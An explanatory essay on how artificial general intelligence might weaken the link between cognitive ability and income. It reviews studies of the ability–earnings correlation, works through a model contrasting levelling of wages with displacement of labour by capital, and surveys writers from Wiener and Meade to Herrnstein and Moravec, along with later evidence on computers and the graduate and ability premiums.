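# How artificial general intelligence could separate economic status from cognitive ability, and what that would do to inequality

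## What ties income to cognitive ability, and what breaking the tie would mean

In rich countries, people who score well on tests of reasoning tend to stay in education longer, work in more respected occupations and earn more. This is partly because careful thinking is scarce. A great deal of work needs it, and until recently only people could do it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all the economically valuable cognitive work that people do. It would end that scarcity, and perhaps much of the advantage that able people now have in the labour market. Incomes could then become more equal or less equal, depending on how the advantage disappeared.

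Some authors also expect AGI to do physical work through robots. If it could draft a contract but not mend a roof, roofers could still sell their labor.

Economic status means a person's position in income, wealth and occupational standing. These often go together, but not always. A newly qualified doctor, for example, may have high occupational standing but little wealth. Cognitive ability means what tests of reasoning, verbal and numerical skill measure, as distinct from schooling and effort. The main reason for treating it as a single ability, according to Strenze's *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (2015), is that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. This pattern held throughout a re-analysis of 460 data sets. Critics answer that a good home and a good school could produce the same pattern.

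In economics, AI is a complement to human work if more of it raises the value of that work, and a substitute if it replaces the work and lowers its value. The same program can be both. Translation software, for example, can help a lawyer serve foreign clients while leaving a translator with fewer clients. Capital is everything productive other than human work, such as buildings, machines, chips and robots, together with the financial claims on them. The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for working; the rest goes to the owners of capital and land. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything.

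### How strong the tie is

The usual starting point for ability and economic status is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, which Strenze first published in 2007. It used only longitudinal studies from Western countries, in which researchers tested people at least three years before recording how they had fared. After correction for measurement error, ability correlated 0.56 with education, 0.43 with occupation and 0.20 with income, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one. When Strenze kept only the samples whose members were, on average, under 19 at the test and over 29 at the follow-up, the correlations for occupation and income rose slightly, to 0.45 and 0.23.

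Ability is therefore much more closely related to how long people study and what job they do than to how much money they make. Its correlation with income in Strenze's data, 0.20, is small by the usual convention in psychology, which counts anything below 0.30 as small. But income is hard to predict from anything. In the same data, its correlation with parental income was also 0.20, and with father's occupation 0.19. Conscientiousness, the personality trait one might expect to matter most at work, had a correlation with income of only 0.07 in another meta-analysis.

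Newer American figures are higher. *More than General Intelligence* (Edwards and DeYoung, 2026) analysed two large cohorts, recruited in 1979 and 1997, whose members had taken a ten-part military aptitude test in their youth. The standardised effect of general ability, which can be read here as a correlation, was 0.63 on education in the older cohort and 0.55 in the younger, 0.53 and 0.47 on occupational status, and 0.34 and 0.28 on income. One likely reason the income figures are higher is that the study averaged each person's income over many years, which smooths out a bad year or a spell of illness. Any study that stops in the twenties will understate the tie, because the effect of ability on income was very small before 25. In the younger cohort it was negative at 21 and 22, presumably because many able people were still studying.

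A German study came out closer to Strenze. For *Occupational Success Across the Lifespan* (2025), education researchers followed about 4,400 people from school to the age of nearly 40. With social background held constant, childhood ability had an effect of about 0.4 on occupational status at every stage of the career. On income the effect was 0.21 at the first job and again at 30. At 40 it was no longer statistically significant, though the researchers' formal tests did not detect a change over time, and fewer participants were still answering by then. In money, 0.21 came to about 13 per cent more pay at the first job for each standard deviation of ability, or some 200 euros a month on a typical starting salary of 1,540. (A standard deviation is a measure of typical distance from the average. On a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above average outscores about five people in six.)

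Researchers know much less about how cognitive ability relates to wealth. Strenze's survey of meta-analyses covers 35 outcomes, from school marks to traffic accidents, but not wealth. Edwards and DeYoung's income figures don't fill the gap, because they include pay, farm and business income but leave out dividends and rent. The tie to wealth is probably looser than the tie to income. Able people earn more and so can save more, but wealth also depends on inheritance, house prices and decades of compounding, none of which requires high ability.

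### The top of the pay scale

Income can be closely tied to cognitive ability in one part of the income range and only loosely in another, which an average correlation does not show. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) asked how able high earners are, rather than the usual question of how much able people earn. They matched official wage records for 59,000 Swedish men to scores from an ability test taken at 18 or 19 for compulsory military service. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about 60,000 euros a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them, yet earned about twice as much as men in the next 2 or 3 per cent (Linköping University, 2023).

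Keuschnigg and colleagues had predicted that the link between ability and income would flatten at the top, on the theory that family background and cumulative advantage govern the highest rewards. Under cumulative advantage, a lucky first promotion leads to a better second one, and so on. Moderately able people also far outnumber exceptionally able ones, so if luck counts for enough, the very top will include many moderately able people who were very lucky.

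The Finnish data do not show the plateau. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), a preliminary note written in reply, used conscript tests and earnings between the ages of 35 and 45, the same ages as in the Swedish work. Below the top tenth of earners, the two countries looked very similar. Average ability was roughly flat across the lower part of the earnings range and began to rise at around the 40th percentile. In the top tenth, the Finnish curve became steeper. Average ability rose by 12 percentile points between the 90th percentile of earnings and the top percentile, compared with 8 between the 80th and the 90th.

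Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg then extended the analysis to Norway. They report the same steepening in both countries, with more than 350,000 men in each, in an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024).

Terviö called the reason for the Swedish difference "a mystery" and offered some guesses. Tax rules may lead top earners to take their income as capital gains in one country and as salary in the other, which would change who counts as a top earner. Future high earners in Sweden may also have put less effort into the test. Neither guess has much evidence behind it yet. So far the plateau looks specific to Sweden, so it should not be the basis for general claims about the rich.

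The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, though. In all three countries, the best-paid 1 per cent of men averaged about one standard deviation above the middle in cognitive ability, which is a clear advantage but far short of genius. All three data sets also leave out women, because only men faced conscription, and none measures returns on capital, which matter most at the highest incomes.

### What it means for one person

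People of similar ability can have very different incomes even though ability and income are correlated. The square of the correlation gives the share of the variation in income that goes along with ability, which is 4 per cent at Strenze's 0.20 and 16 per cent at 0.40. If ability and the logarithm of income both follow bell curves, the abler of two people picked at random will have the higher income about 56 times in 100 when the correlation is 0.20 and about 63 times in 100 when it is 0.40, compared with 50 times if there were no relation. At 0.20, someone who outscores five people in six on ability can expect a higher income than about 58 per cent of people.

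The Finnish records show the same pattern in actual people, with many able men earning little and many men with ordinary scores earning well. By Terviö's figures, a man at the 10th percentile of earnings who scored better than three quarters of the men at that level would have ranked slightly above the middle in ability among men at the 80th percentile of earnings.

Even a modest correlation becomes visible at the extremes. In Finland, 29 per cent of the top percentile of earners had scored in the highest of nine bands, which was designed to hold about 4 per cent of test-takers, though rising scores had enlarged it somewhat by then. A young person with a high score is therefore more likely than others to become a top earner, but still has no strong reason to expect it.

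### Why able people earn more

None of this proves that ability causes the higher pay. Strenze sets out three rival accounts. On the psychometric account, ability helps people solve problems at work, and employers pay for the results. On the environmental account, prosperous and educated parents raise both their children's test scores and their children's incomes, so the score mainly reflects family background. On the credentialist account, the score itself helps people get into colleges and jobs, because colleges and employers use tests to select applicants.

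High pay can't explain the better test scores, because people took the tests years before they earned the pay. Family background is harder to rule out as an explanation. Strenze reviews many studies in which ability still predicted success after the researchers had controlled for parents' education, occupation and income. In most of them, family background also had a separate effect.

Comparing siblings is a better test because they share parents and a home. Edwards and DeYoung compared siblings in the 1979 cohort and found that the abler one tended to do better. The effect of ability on occupational status was 0.40 between siblings and 0.53 between families, so a shared upbringing can explain some of the tie but not most of it. Siblings still differ in health, personality and interests, however. Edwards and DeYoung raise the problem of interests in relation to narrower skills. A teenager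 who likes cars will read about them, score well on the car questions and perhaps become a mechanic, so interest alone may explain both the score and the job.

Schooling also links ability to income. *Occupational Success Across the Lifespan* found that childhood ability had no separate effect on income once years of education and grades were included in the model. Able children earned more because they had gone further in school. The ability premium is economists' term for the extra pay that goes with higher cognitive ability among people with the same schooling. Its size varies between countries and has changed over the decades, and in these German data it was close to zero. Germany may be a special case, since its employers rely heavily on specific vocational certificates. American and British employers have less informative certificates to go on, so they have more reason to look for ability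 directly.

These accounts lead to different forecasts for AGI. If employers pay for problem-solving, cheap machine problem-solving would directly weaken the advantage of high ability. If they pay for certificates, the tie could last for years after it stopped being useful, because able people would keep earning degrees and employers would keep asking for them. To the extent that test scores reflect family advantage, AGI would leave that advantage in place, and the children of the rich would still inherit. The sibling evidence favours a real effect of ability, and the German evidence suggests that much of this effect comes through schooling, so the tie could loosen more slowly than the machines improve.

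### Two ways to break the tie

The link between ability and income could weaken in two ways. One is levelling, in which pay gaps between more and less able people shrink. This could happen if everyone had the same excellent AI adviser, so that a mediocre analyst did nearly as well as a brilliant one. AI would then complement most people's work, especially the work of those who had been worse at it. The other is displacement by capital, in which AI substitutes for human work so thoroughly that pay becomes a small part of income, and most income goes to whoever owns the machines.

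A made-up economy shows how much the results of the two differ. In it, annual wages average 60 (in thousands of any currency) with a standard deviation of 30, and correlate 0.4 with ability. That correlation is somewhat higher than the estimates for income given earlier, which makes the tie easier to see. Income from capital averages 20 with a standard deviation of 20, and correlates 0.1 with ability. The 0.1 is an assumption, because good data on wealth are lacking. Wages and capital income are assumed to be uncorrelated.

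Total income then averages 80. For uncorrelated quantities the squares of the standard deviations add up, so the standard deviation of total income is the square root of 30² + 20², or about 36. Dividing by the average gives 0.45, a simple measure of inequality that, unlike the Gini coefficient, does not require the whole distribution. The correlation between ability and total income is

(0.4 × 30 + 0.1 × 20) / 36 ≈ 0.39.

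In the levelling scenario, the standard deviation of wages falls to 15 and their correlation with ability falls to 0.1, while everything else stays the same. In the displacement scenario, every wage falls to a tenth of its original size and every capital income grows tenfold.

| | Starting point | Levelling | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages: average (standard deviation) | 60 (30) | 60 (15) | 6 (3) |
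| Correlation of wages with ability | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Capital income: average (standard deviation) | 20 (20) | 20 (20) | 200 (200) |
| Correlation of capital income with ability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Labour share | 75% | 75% | 3% |
| Correlation of total income with ability | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Standard deviation of total income ÷ average | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.97 |

Levelling and displacement weaken the correlation between test scores and income by about the same amount, but inequality falls by almost a third under levelling and more than doubles under displacement. These inequality figures do not depend on the assumed correlations with ability, so using Strenze's 0.20 for wages would not change them.

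The levelling column generously assumes that AI would halve the spread of wages. At a correlation of 0.4, ability accounts for only 16 per cent of the variance in wages. If AI removed that part alone, the standard deviation of wages would fall from 30 to about 27.5, and overall inequality from 0.45 to about 0.43. To halve the spread, AI would also have to narrow the gaps that come from experience, training, employer and luck. It might, since a tool that makes up for a lack of talent may also make up for a lack of practice. But removing the effect of ability on pay would reduce inequality only slightly by itself, and not at all if some other trait took ability's place in setting pay.

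Under displacement, the correlation between ability and wages does not change, and able people still out-earn their colleagues by the same proportion. But this no longer matters, because wages now make up only 3 per cent of income. Average income rises from 80 to 206, while the income of a person who earns the average wage and owns nothing falls from 60 to 6.

The way people hold capital drives the inequality in that column. Wealth is more concentrated than pay, so the example gives capital income a spread as large as its average. If the displacement stays the same but everyone receives exactly 200 from capital, the measure of inequality drops from 0.97 to about 0.015. The correlation between ability and total income goes back up to 0.4, because only wages then differ between people, but those differences are too small for anyone to mind.

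## Early arguments about brains, merit and machines, 1948 to 1994

Writers argued about ability, machines and income decades before AGI looked feasible, but they formed two largely separate groups. One group, mostly sociologists and psychologists, thought modern economies were sorting people more and more strictly by ability. The other, mostly mathematicians, economists and computer scientists, thought machines would lower the market value of human mental work. If both were right, economic rewards were becoming more dependent on ability shortly before machines would reduce what that ability could earn.

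### A society sorted by ability

Michael Young, a British sociologist, popularized the word "meritocracy" with his satire *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958), a fictional history of Britain narrated by a complacent scholar in 2034. In this Britain, merit means intelligence plus effort. Schools and employers test everybody, so clever children from poor families move up and dull ones from rich families move down.

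Young thought such a society would be cruel. A labourer under the old class system could blame his position on snobbery or bad luck. In Young's 2034, the people at the bottom have had every chance, and everyone, including them, believes they deserve to be there. They have also lost their natural leaders, because the schools picked out the clever children early and promoted them. Machines have left many of the less able without work in industry, so the government employs them as domestic servants. The story ends with a revolt in which the narrator dies.

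Richard Herrnstein, a psychologist at Harvard, meant a similar picture as a forecast. His article "I.Q." appeared in *The Atlantic* in September 1971. Caploe, in *Herrnstein in 'The Atlantic' Predicts American Meritocracy*, set out the argument for readers of the Harvard student newspaper. In slightly different words, it runs:

1. People differ in mental ability partly because of what they inherit.
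2. Success requires mental ability.
3. Income and prestige depend on success.
4. So social standing depends partly on what people inherit.

Herrnstein added that fairer societies would strengthen the effect. If every child had good food and good schools, upbringing would vary less, and genes would account for more of the differences that remained. Able children would leave the lower classes and marry other able people, a result Time magazine summed up as "hereditary castes".

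The four steps are reasonable, but they do not lead to castes, because "partly" could mean very little. Herrnstein put the heritability of IQ (the share of its variation within a given population that is associated with genetic differences) at about 80 per cent. In Strenze's data, ability is associated with 4 per cent of the variation in income and about 18 per cent of the variation in occupation. Even if ability caused the whole correlation, genes acting through ability would account for about 3 per cent of the variation in income and 15 per cent in occupation. Children of very able parents also tend to be less able than their parents, which opens places at the top in every generation.

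Herrnstein's critics also disputed his evidence. Michael Useem, a Harvard sociologist, told Caploe that social mobility showed no trend towards a more open society, so Herrnstein was treating a possibility as a fact. In *A Public Statement on the Herrnstein Controversy*, Neal, Putnam and colleagues (1972) objected to his assertion that Americans already lived with "an inherited stratification".

The figure of 80 per cent rested partly on 122 pairs of identical twins raised apart. The British psychologist Cyril Burt supplied 53 of those pairs, and few researchers now trust his data. In 1974 the psychologist Leon Kamin pointed out that some of Burt's correlations had stayed the same to three decimal places while the number of twins grew. Later twin studies without Burt's data still found high heritability in adults, about 70 per cent in one American study from 1990.

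In *Mysteries of the Meritocracy* (1974), the economist Arthur Goldberger checked three pages of Herrnstein's follow-up book against Barbara Burks's 1928 adoption study, which they described. Herrnstein had written that adopted children's IQs were closer to their natural parents' than to their adoptive parents', but Burks had never tested the natural parents. More than half of the adoptive fathers were professionals, business owners or managers, and only 2 per cent were unskilled labourers, so the homes differed too little to show the effect of a really bad home. The geneticist Sewall Wright had also shown that Burks's data were compatible with a heritability of 49 to 81 per cent, depending on the model.

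### The Bell Curve

Herrnstein returned to the subject with the political scientist Charles Murray in *The Bell Curve* (1994). They argued that American universities had come to select students by test scores, that well-paid jobs increasingly required high ability, and that able people were marrying each other. In their view, this was creating a "cognitive elite" that lived and worked apart from everyone else, while class and parental income had less influence on access to education and jobs than ever before in American history. They also pointed out that pay had been rising faster for skilled workers than for unskilled ones since the late 1970s. The economist James Heckman summarised and criticised the book in *Cracked Bell* (1995), a review in the magazine *Reason*.

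Herrnstein and Murray drew their main new evidence from the American cohort recruited in 1979 (later also used by Edwards and DeYoung). They compared the effects of a young person's test score with the effects of an index of parents' education, occupation and income. Low scores were associated with poverty, unemployment, dropping out of school and welfare, and for most of these outcomes the score was a stronger predictor than the index. They estimated that a white youth of average ability from a very poor home had nearly a 90 per cent chance of being out of poverty at about 30.

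Critics doubted that this comparison was fair. Participants were about 15 to 23 when they took the test, which included mathematics and vocabulary taught in school, so part of the apparent effect of ability could have been the effect of schooling. The parental index was also crude. It left out the neighbourhood, the school and the number of siblings, among other things, and a poor measure of background tends to inflate the estimated effect of the test score. Claude Fischer and five other Berkeley sociologists reanalysed the data with a better measure of background in *Inequality by Design* (1996). They found that social environment mattered at least as much as the test score for the risk of poverty.

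The biologist Stephen Jay Gould complained that *The Bell Curve* put its weakest numbers in an appendix. These numbers showed that ability and background together usually explained only a small part of the variation in how people fared, which weakens the idea of a cognitive elite.

The most bitter dispute concerned race. Herrnstein and Murray thought it highly likely that both genes and environment contributed to the average difference between black and white Americans' scores, though they declined to say how much. High heritability within each group does not support a genetic explanation for the difference between groups. If two handfuls of the same mixed seed are sown, one in good soil and one in poor, the plants' average heights will differ because of the soil, even if all the differences within each plot are genetic.

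The sibling comparisons described earlier are a better response to the criticism about family background than the one the book gave. The forecast of ever stricter sorting has less support, because the link between ability and status was slightly weaker in Edwards and DeYoung's younger cohort than in the older one.

### Machines that cheapen the mind

The other line of thought began earlier, with the mathematician Norbert Wiener of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. During the Second World War he worked on machines that correct their own aim, and he saw that a computer connected to sensors and motors could run a factory. In *Cybernetics* (1948), he compared this with the first industrial revolution, which had devalued the human arm. No labourer with a pick and shovel could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He wrote that a second revolution would devalue the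 brain in the same way, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions".

Wiener thought skilled scientists and administrators might survive the second industrial revolution, as skilled carpenters, mechanics and dressmakers had to some degree survived the first. But the average person of mediocre attainments or less would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". In this forecast, income depends more on ability before it stops depending on it, because at first only the ablest still have something to sell.

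Wiener's answer was a society based on values "other than buying or selling", but he offered no plan for getting there. He took his warning to officials of the CIO, an American union federation, who listened sympathetically but could do little. Two years later, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he wrote that the machine "plays no favorites" between manual and white-collar labour.

In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), James Meade, a British economist who later won a Nobel prize, worked out how such an economy would affect incomes. He distinguished what workers produce on average from what one more worker would add. Suppose an automated factory with ten workers produces goods worth £1 million per worker, but an eleventh would add only £5,000. A competitive employer would pay the eleventh no more than £5,000, and if workers are interchangeable, the first ten would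 get no more either. Automation could therefore raise average output enormously while wages stayed the same or fell, and the difference would go to the owners.

Meade put this in a formula. Let *q* be the share of all personal income that comes from earnings. Let *p* be the richest group's share of property income, and *l* its share of earnings. Then the group's share of all income is

*i* = *p*(1 − *q*) + *lq*.

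Meade estimated that the richest 5 per cent in Britain in 1959 received 66 per cent of property income and 17 per cent of earnings. With earnings at 85 per cent of all income, this group received 24 per cent of the total. If automation lowered the earnings share to 75 per cent, the group's share would rise to 29 per cent. Meade did not go further, but the same formula gives 61 per cent if earnings fall to 10 per cent of income, even if the distributions of property and earnings stay the same. This is the displacement case from the previous section's made-up economy, with real British figures.

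Meade called the outcome the "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise" and found it hideous. The automated industries would need too few workers to hold wages up, and everyone else would compete to supply what the very rich wanted, as butlers, footmen and kitchen maids. Crooked Timber's *Piketty, Meade and Predistribution* (2015) likens this to the return of nineteenth-century concentrations of wealth that the economist Thomas Piketty later predicted. The two are alike partly because Meade, too, thought large fortunes earned higher returns than small savings.

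Meade considered four remedies:

- **Minimum wages through unions or law.** These would protect workers who kept their jobs, but employers would hire fewer people. Those shut out would be unemployed, or would crowd into unprotected work and push its pay down.
- **Taxes and benefits.** Wages could then be as low as efficiency required without leaving anyone poor. But the very high tax rates would discourage work, saving and risk-taking, and people without property would still lack the security and independence that it gives.
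- **Spreading private property.** Meade wanted to tax each gift or inheritance according to how much the recipient had already received in gifts and inheritances over a lifetime. Rich people could then reduce the tax by leaving money to those who had inherited little.
- **Public ownership of wealth.** The state would collect the profits and could pay everyone an equal "social dividend". It need not manage the companies, since what matters is who ends up with the income.

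He favoured a mixture of the last two on top of the existing welfare state, and later plans for shared ownership draw on both. Britain was far from net public ownership. By his figures, the state managed 42 per cent of the country's real property but owed so much that its net share was minus 14 per cent.

Meade was also the only author to join the two lines of thought. He warned that equal opportunity is different from equal outcomes. If universities chose students purely by ability, able people would earn more, save more and end up with more property, and "this rise of the meritocracy" could make wealth more unequal. He added that automation might even make it efficient to train a few technicians very thoroughly and neglect the rest.

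Meade's evidence on inheritance was weak. He reported that higher professionals had an average IQ of 139.7 and their children 120.8, while unskilled workers averaged 84.9 and their children 92.6. The same numbers appear in a 1961 paper by Burt, and in 1978 the psychologist Donald Dorfman argued in *Science* that Burt had made them up. Meade also called himself a believer in eugenics. He wanted easier access to contraception, particularly for the poor, and higher taxes on high earners without children, though he ruled out compulsion.

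### Workers and horses

The best-known image for the warning came from Wassily Leontief, a Nobel-winning American economist, who compared workers to horses. Tractors had replaced horses on farms, and no economic law had guaranteed the horses other work. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) used the comparison at first to show that output per worker can mislead. As tractors arrived, the harvest per remaining horse rose, so horses seemed to become more productive just when farmers were getting rid of them. One of his researchers had visited a new copper smelter that cost 450 million dollars and needed fewer than fifty men per shift.

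He went further in a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), reposted by the blog Fabius Maximus (2015). Cutting a horse's oats might have delayed its replacement by the tractor, he argued, but tractors kept improving and a horse has to eat something. Wage cuts could likewise delay machines for a while, but pay can only fall so far. He held that machines could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions. In a 1982 passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he wrote that computers were taking over white-collar work, starting with simple mental tasks and moving on to harder ones.

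The comparison with horses shows that a new technology can make a whole class of workers useless, however cheaply they work. It is weaker as a guide to what happens to people, because horses could do only a few things, while a displaced weaver could learn to drive a train. *Does More Technology Create Unemployment?*, a free-market reply, notes that the machines the Luddites smashed in the early 1800s helped raise most people above subsistence. Leontief's answer was that people had moved from muscle work to brain work, and machines were now starting to do that too.

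Leontief himself pointed out a happier difference, that people can vote. He proposed shorter working hours, with public payments to make up the lost income. He did not want employers to make it up through higher wages, because that would speed the replacement of workers. He did not expect machines to replace "creative imagination", but thought only a few outstanding people could make a name by it.

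The AI researcher Nils Nilsson (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, was more optimistic. He expected AI to drastically reduce the need for toil, and reported that many of his colleagues thought machines would surpass human mental abilities in twenty years, or surely in fifty. He found it odd that people feared having less work to do, since most would rather do something other than their jobs. They feared it partly because a job is how most people get an income, and partly because many also get their sense of worth from it. But people could keep an income after machines took over their work if they had some other claim on what the machines produced. This was also the thinking behind early calls for a guaranteed income.

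### Moravec's observation

Wiener and Leontief expected machines to start with simple mental work and move on to harder work. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a reason to doubt that order. In *Mind Children* (1988) he observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about.

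Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly died. The machinery is now so good that people don't notice it working. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people do it slowly and with effort. That is why picking up a cup feels easier than algebra, even though it takes far more steps. He estimated that matching the retina alone would need about a billion calculations a second, which only a supercomputer could manage at the time.

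A skill pays well if it is useful and few people have it. Advanced mathematics can pay well because few people can do it, while restaurants need not pay much for clearing tables because almost everyone can. But how rare a skill is among people does not show how hard it would be for a machine. Software might therefore replace actuaries before robots could replace cleaners.

If events happened in that order, able people would lose their advantage early, while much manual work would keep its value. Cleaners might not gain, though, if former actuaries competed for their jobs. In *The Language Instinct* (1994), the psychologist Steven Pinker similarly expected machines to threaten stock analysts and petrochemical engineers, while gardeners and cooks stayed safe for decades.

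The observation is about how hard individual tasks are for computers, but most jobs combine several tasks. A surgeon needs manual skill as well as knowledge, and a barrister has to judge how jurors are reacting. Many badly paid office jobs consist almost entirely of tasks that are easy for computers, such as copying and filing.

### How the forecasts stood in the 1990s

Wiener was right that machines would take over routine decisions, but he was badly wrong about the timing. In August 1950 he warned of a "decade or more of ruin and despair", according to a Brooklyn newspaper report reposted by the blog Afflictor. In 1964 he called unemployment from automation "no longer conjectural". American unemployment was then about 5 per cent, and it fell below 4 per cent within two years. Between 1948 and 1994 the number of Americans in work rose from about 58 million to 123 million.

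The same growth in jobs counts against Leontief's more alarming passages, but less against his detailed study with Faye Duchin, in which they concluded that automation need not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000, provided the economy adjusted. Leontief was right about white-collar work but wrong about trade. In 1983 he expected factories to return to rich countries as automation made cheap labour less important, but manufacturers kept moving production to Asia.

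Meade's paradise had not arrived either. Most British income still came from work, and the share of personal wealth that the richest 1 per cent owned fell from 42 per cent in his figures for 1960 to under 20 per cent in official estimates for the early 1990s, partly because more people owned homes. From 1980 the government sold council houses to their tenants on a large scale, a measure close to one that Meade had suggested. His reasoning was still untested, because it was conditional on a large fall in the share of income from work, and that had not happened.

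Young saw early that people who rise by examinations may come to believe they deserve everything they have. He did not foresee that most of Britain would stop sorting children at 11 from the 1960s on. Herrnstein was right that workers with few skills would struggle, and he and Murray were right that employers were paying more for skill. But neither the 1971 article nor the 1994 book showed that inherited ability was turning classes into castes. Nilsson's colleagues still had time left, although many of the AI programs companies bought in the 1980s proved too brittle to keep.

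Moravec was right about what machines could and couldn't do. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, while a human assistant moved its pieces. But Moravec's observation also suggested an effect on pay that had not appeared. Computers were replacing typists and bookkeeping clerks, while the professionals whose reasoning was supposed to be easy to automate were earning more than ever.

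## What computers did to the pay of able people, 1980s to 2022

Economists usually explain the rising pay of professionals in the 1980s and 1990s by skill-biased technical change, meaning new technology that raises demand for skilled workers relative to unskilled ones. Computers replaced clerks who did routine work but gave lawyers and engineers faster calculations and better information, so employers wanted more graduates. Where that demand grew faster than the number of graduates, the graduate premium (how much more graduates earn than non-graduates) went up.

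In the United States, the graduate pay premium rose quickly from the early 1980s until about 2000 and then flattened. *Working in an Immaterial World* (O'Mahony, Robinson and Vecchi, 2026) covers the United States, Britain and six EU countries from 1995 to 2019. The premium fell in most of them, starting in the early 2000s. Industries that invested more in computing still tended to pay graduates relatively more, but graduates had become so numerous that their premium shrank anyway. The economist Paul Beaudry and two colleagues, whose work the paper reviews, think demand for graduates weakened too, so that after 2000 graduates took jobs that less educated people used to hold.

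### Graduates and able people

This account uses degrees to measure skill, partly because surveys record degrees and seldom record ability. But graduates can earn more because of what they learned, the certificate itself, or the ability they already had, and technology does not necessarily affect all three in the same way. For example, an accountant with a spreadsheet still has to know tax law but no longer has to be quick at arithmetic.

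As more people go to university, the average ability of graduates also changes. The share of British people aged 17 to 30 in higher education rose from 5 per cent in 1960 to 43 per cent in 2007. Ichino, Rustichini and Zanella measured the effect in *College, cognitive ability, and socioeconomic disadvantage* (*The Review of Economic Studies*, 2026). On a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, graduates born between 1940 and 1954 averaged 110.3, and those born between 1970 and 1984 averaged 108.2. Among people who had qualified for university but had no degree, the average fell from 101.8 to 97.3.

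Both averages could fall because the new graduates were abler than most non-graduates but less able than most existing graduates. A reform of school exams in 1988 also helped more people qualify for university. A comparison of graduates with non-graduates across several decades therefore partly reflects changes in who graduated. Ashworth et al. (2021) raise the same problem for the United States, where students had also begun to graduate later and do more paid work before finishing.

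### The British evidence

Ichino and colleagues used Understanding Society, a large household survey that gave its members six short tests of memory, verbal and numerical skill between 2011 and 2013. Their main sample was 17,890 white people born in the UK between 1940 and 1984 who had the qualifications to apply to university. Because these people took the tests as adults, a degree might have raised their scores. The researchers checked this using another British study, which had tested its members at ages 5, 10 and 34. The gap between future graduates and the rest grew up to the age of 10 but not between 10 and 34, so university probably did not cause it.

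They then divided workers into six kinds: graduates and non-graduates in each third of the ability range. Each kind has a productivity weight *a* and a number of workers *x*, and output depends on the sum of *a* × *x*^ρ over all six, where ρ sets how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with another. If employers pay each worker what one more worker of that kind would add, the wages *w* of any two kinds satisfy

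*w*₁/*w*₂ = (*a*₁/*a*₂) × (*x*₁/*x*₂)^(ρ − 1).

The researchers set ρ at 0.584, from an earlier estimate for Britain by David Card and Thomas Lemieux. At that value, if one kind of worker doubles in number relative to another, its relative pay falls by a quarter unless its relative productivity rises. The researchers took pay and headcounts from the survey, then estimated the productivity weights.

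| Ratio of productivity weights | Born 1940–54 | Born 1955–69 | Born 1970–84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates: top third of ability ÷ bottom third | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Non-graduates: top third ÷ bottom third | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Top third: graduates ÷ non-graduates | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.34 |
| Middle third: graduates ÷ non-graduates | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Bottom third: graduates ÷ non-graduates | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

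The changes along each row matter more than the levels, because what a worker adds also depends on how scarce that kind of worker is. A ratio below 1 therefore does not mean that graduates produced less. Between the oldest and the youngest cohort, graduates gained relative to non-graduates at every level of ability, as the standard account predicts, but able people lost relative to less able people with the same education.

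Ichino and colleagues think computers explain both changes. They imagine a firm that buys design software for two architects, one much abler than the other. The software helps the weaker architect more, since he needed it more. Tafti (2024), a working paper they cite, found this pattern in surgery, where robots reduced the advantage of the better surgeons.

Among graduates, predicted lifetime earnings rose markedly for the bottom third of ability and slipped for the other two thirds. Among non-graduates, they rose for the bottom and top thirds and fell for the middle. The graduate premium therefore rose for less able people and fell for the most able. In the youngest cohort, a degree was associated with about 30 per cent higher lifetime earnings in the bottom and middle thirds and 25 per cent in the top third. The overall premium was flat. An earlier version, *College education, intelligence,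 and disadvantage* (2022), reported a falling premium, so the earnings estimates are somewhat sensitive to data and method.

### The American evidence

Gonzalo Castex and Evgenia Dechter (2014) compared workers in their late twenties from the two American cohorts that Edwards and DeYoung later used, recruited in 1979 and 1997. Test scores from adolescence had much less effect on wages in the younger cohort. David Deming (2017) confirmed this decline and found that the reward for social skills had grown. His explanation is that people who work well with others can divide up tasks more efficiently, and computers are poor at this.

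If Deming is right, social skill partly replaced cognitive ability in setting pay. Per-Anders Edin and colleagues also found that the reward for teamwork and leadership grew in Sweden, though the reward for cognitive skill there was roughly stable. The American comparison is less secure because the two cohorts answered different questions about social skills.

Hellerstein, Luo and Urzúa (2024) tested the decline again in *Toward an Understanding of the Returns to Cognitive Skills Across Cohorts*, using wages between the ages of 25 and 39. For white men, scoring one standard deviation higher on the test was associated with about 22 per cent higher pay in the older cohort and 15 per cent in the younger. Among white men with the same schooling, this premium fell from about 12 to 5 per cent. Among white women with the same schooling, it fell from about 12 to 9 per cent, a change that could more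 easily be due to chance.

But the decline for men appears to come from the lower end of the score range. The younger cohort included more men with very low scores, and between roughly the 5th and 20th percentiles, pay hardly rose with the score. This flattens a straight line fitted to the whole cohort. When Hellerstein and colleagues adjusted the younger cohort to have the older cohort's spread of scores, the decline disappeared for men but grew for women. They did not hold schooling constant here, so the ability premium may still have fallen. For white men, though, the evidence points to a change near the bottom of the range and does not show that employers stopped paying for high ability.

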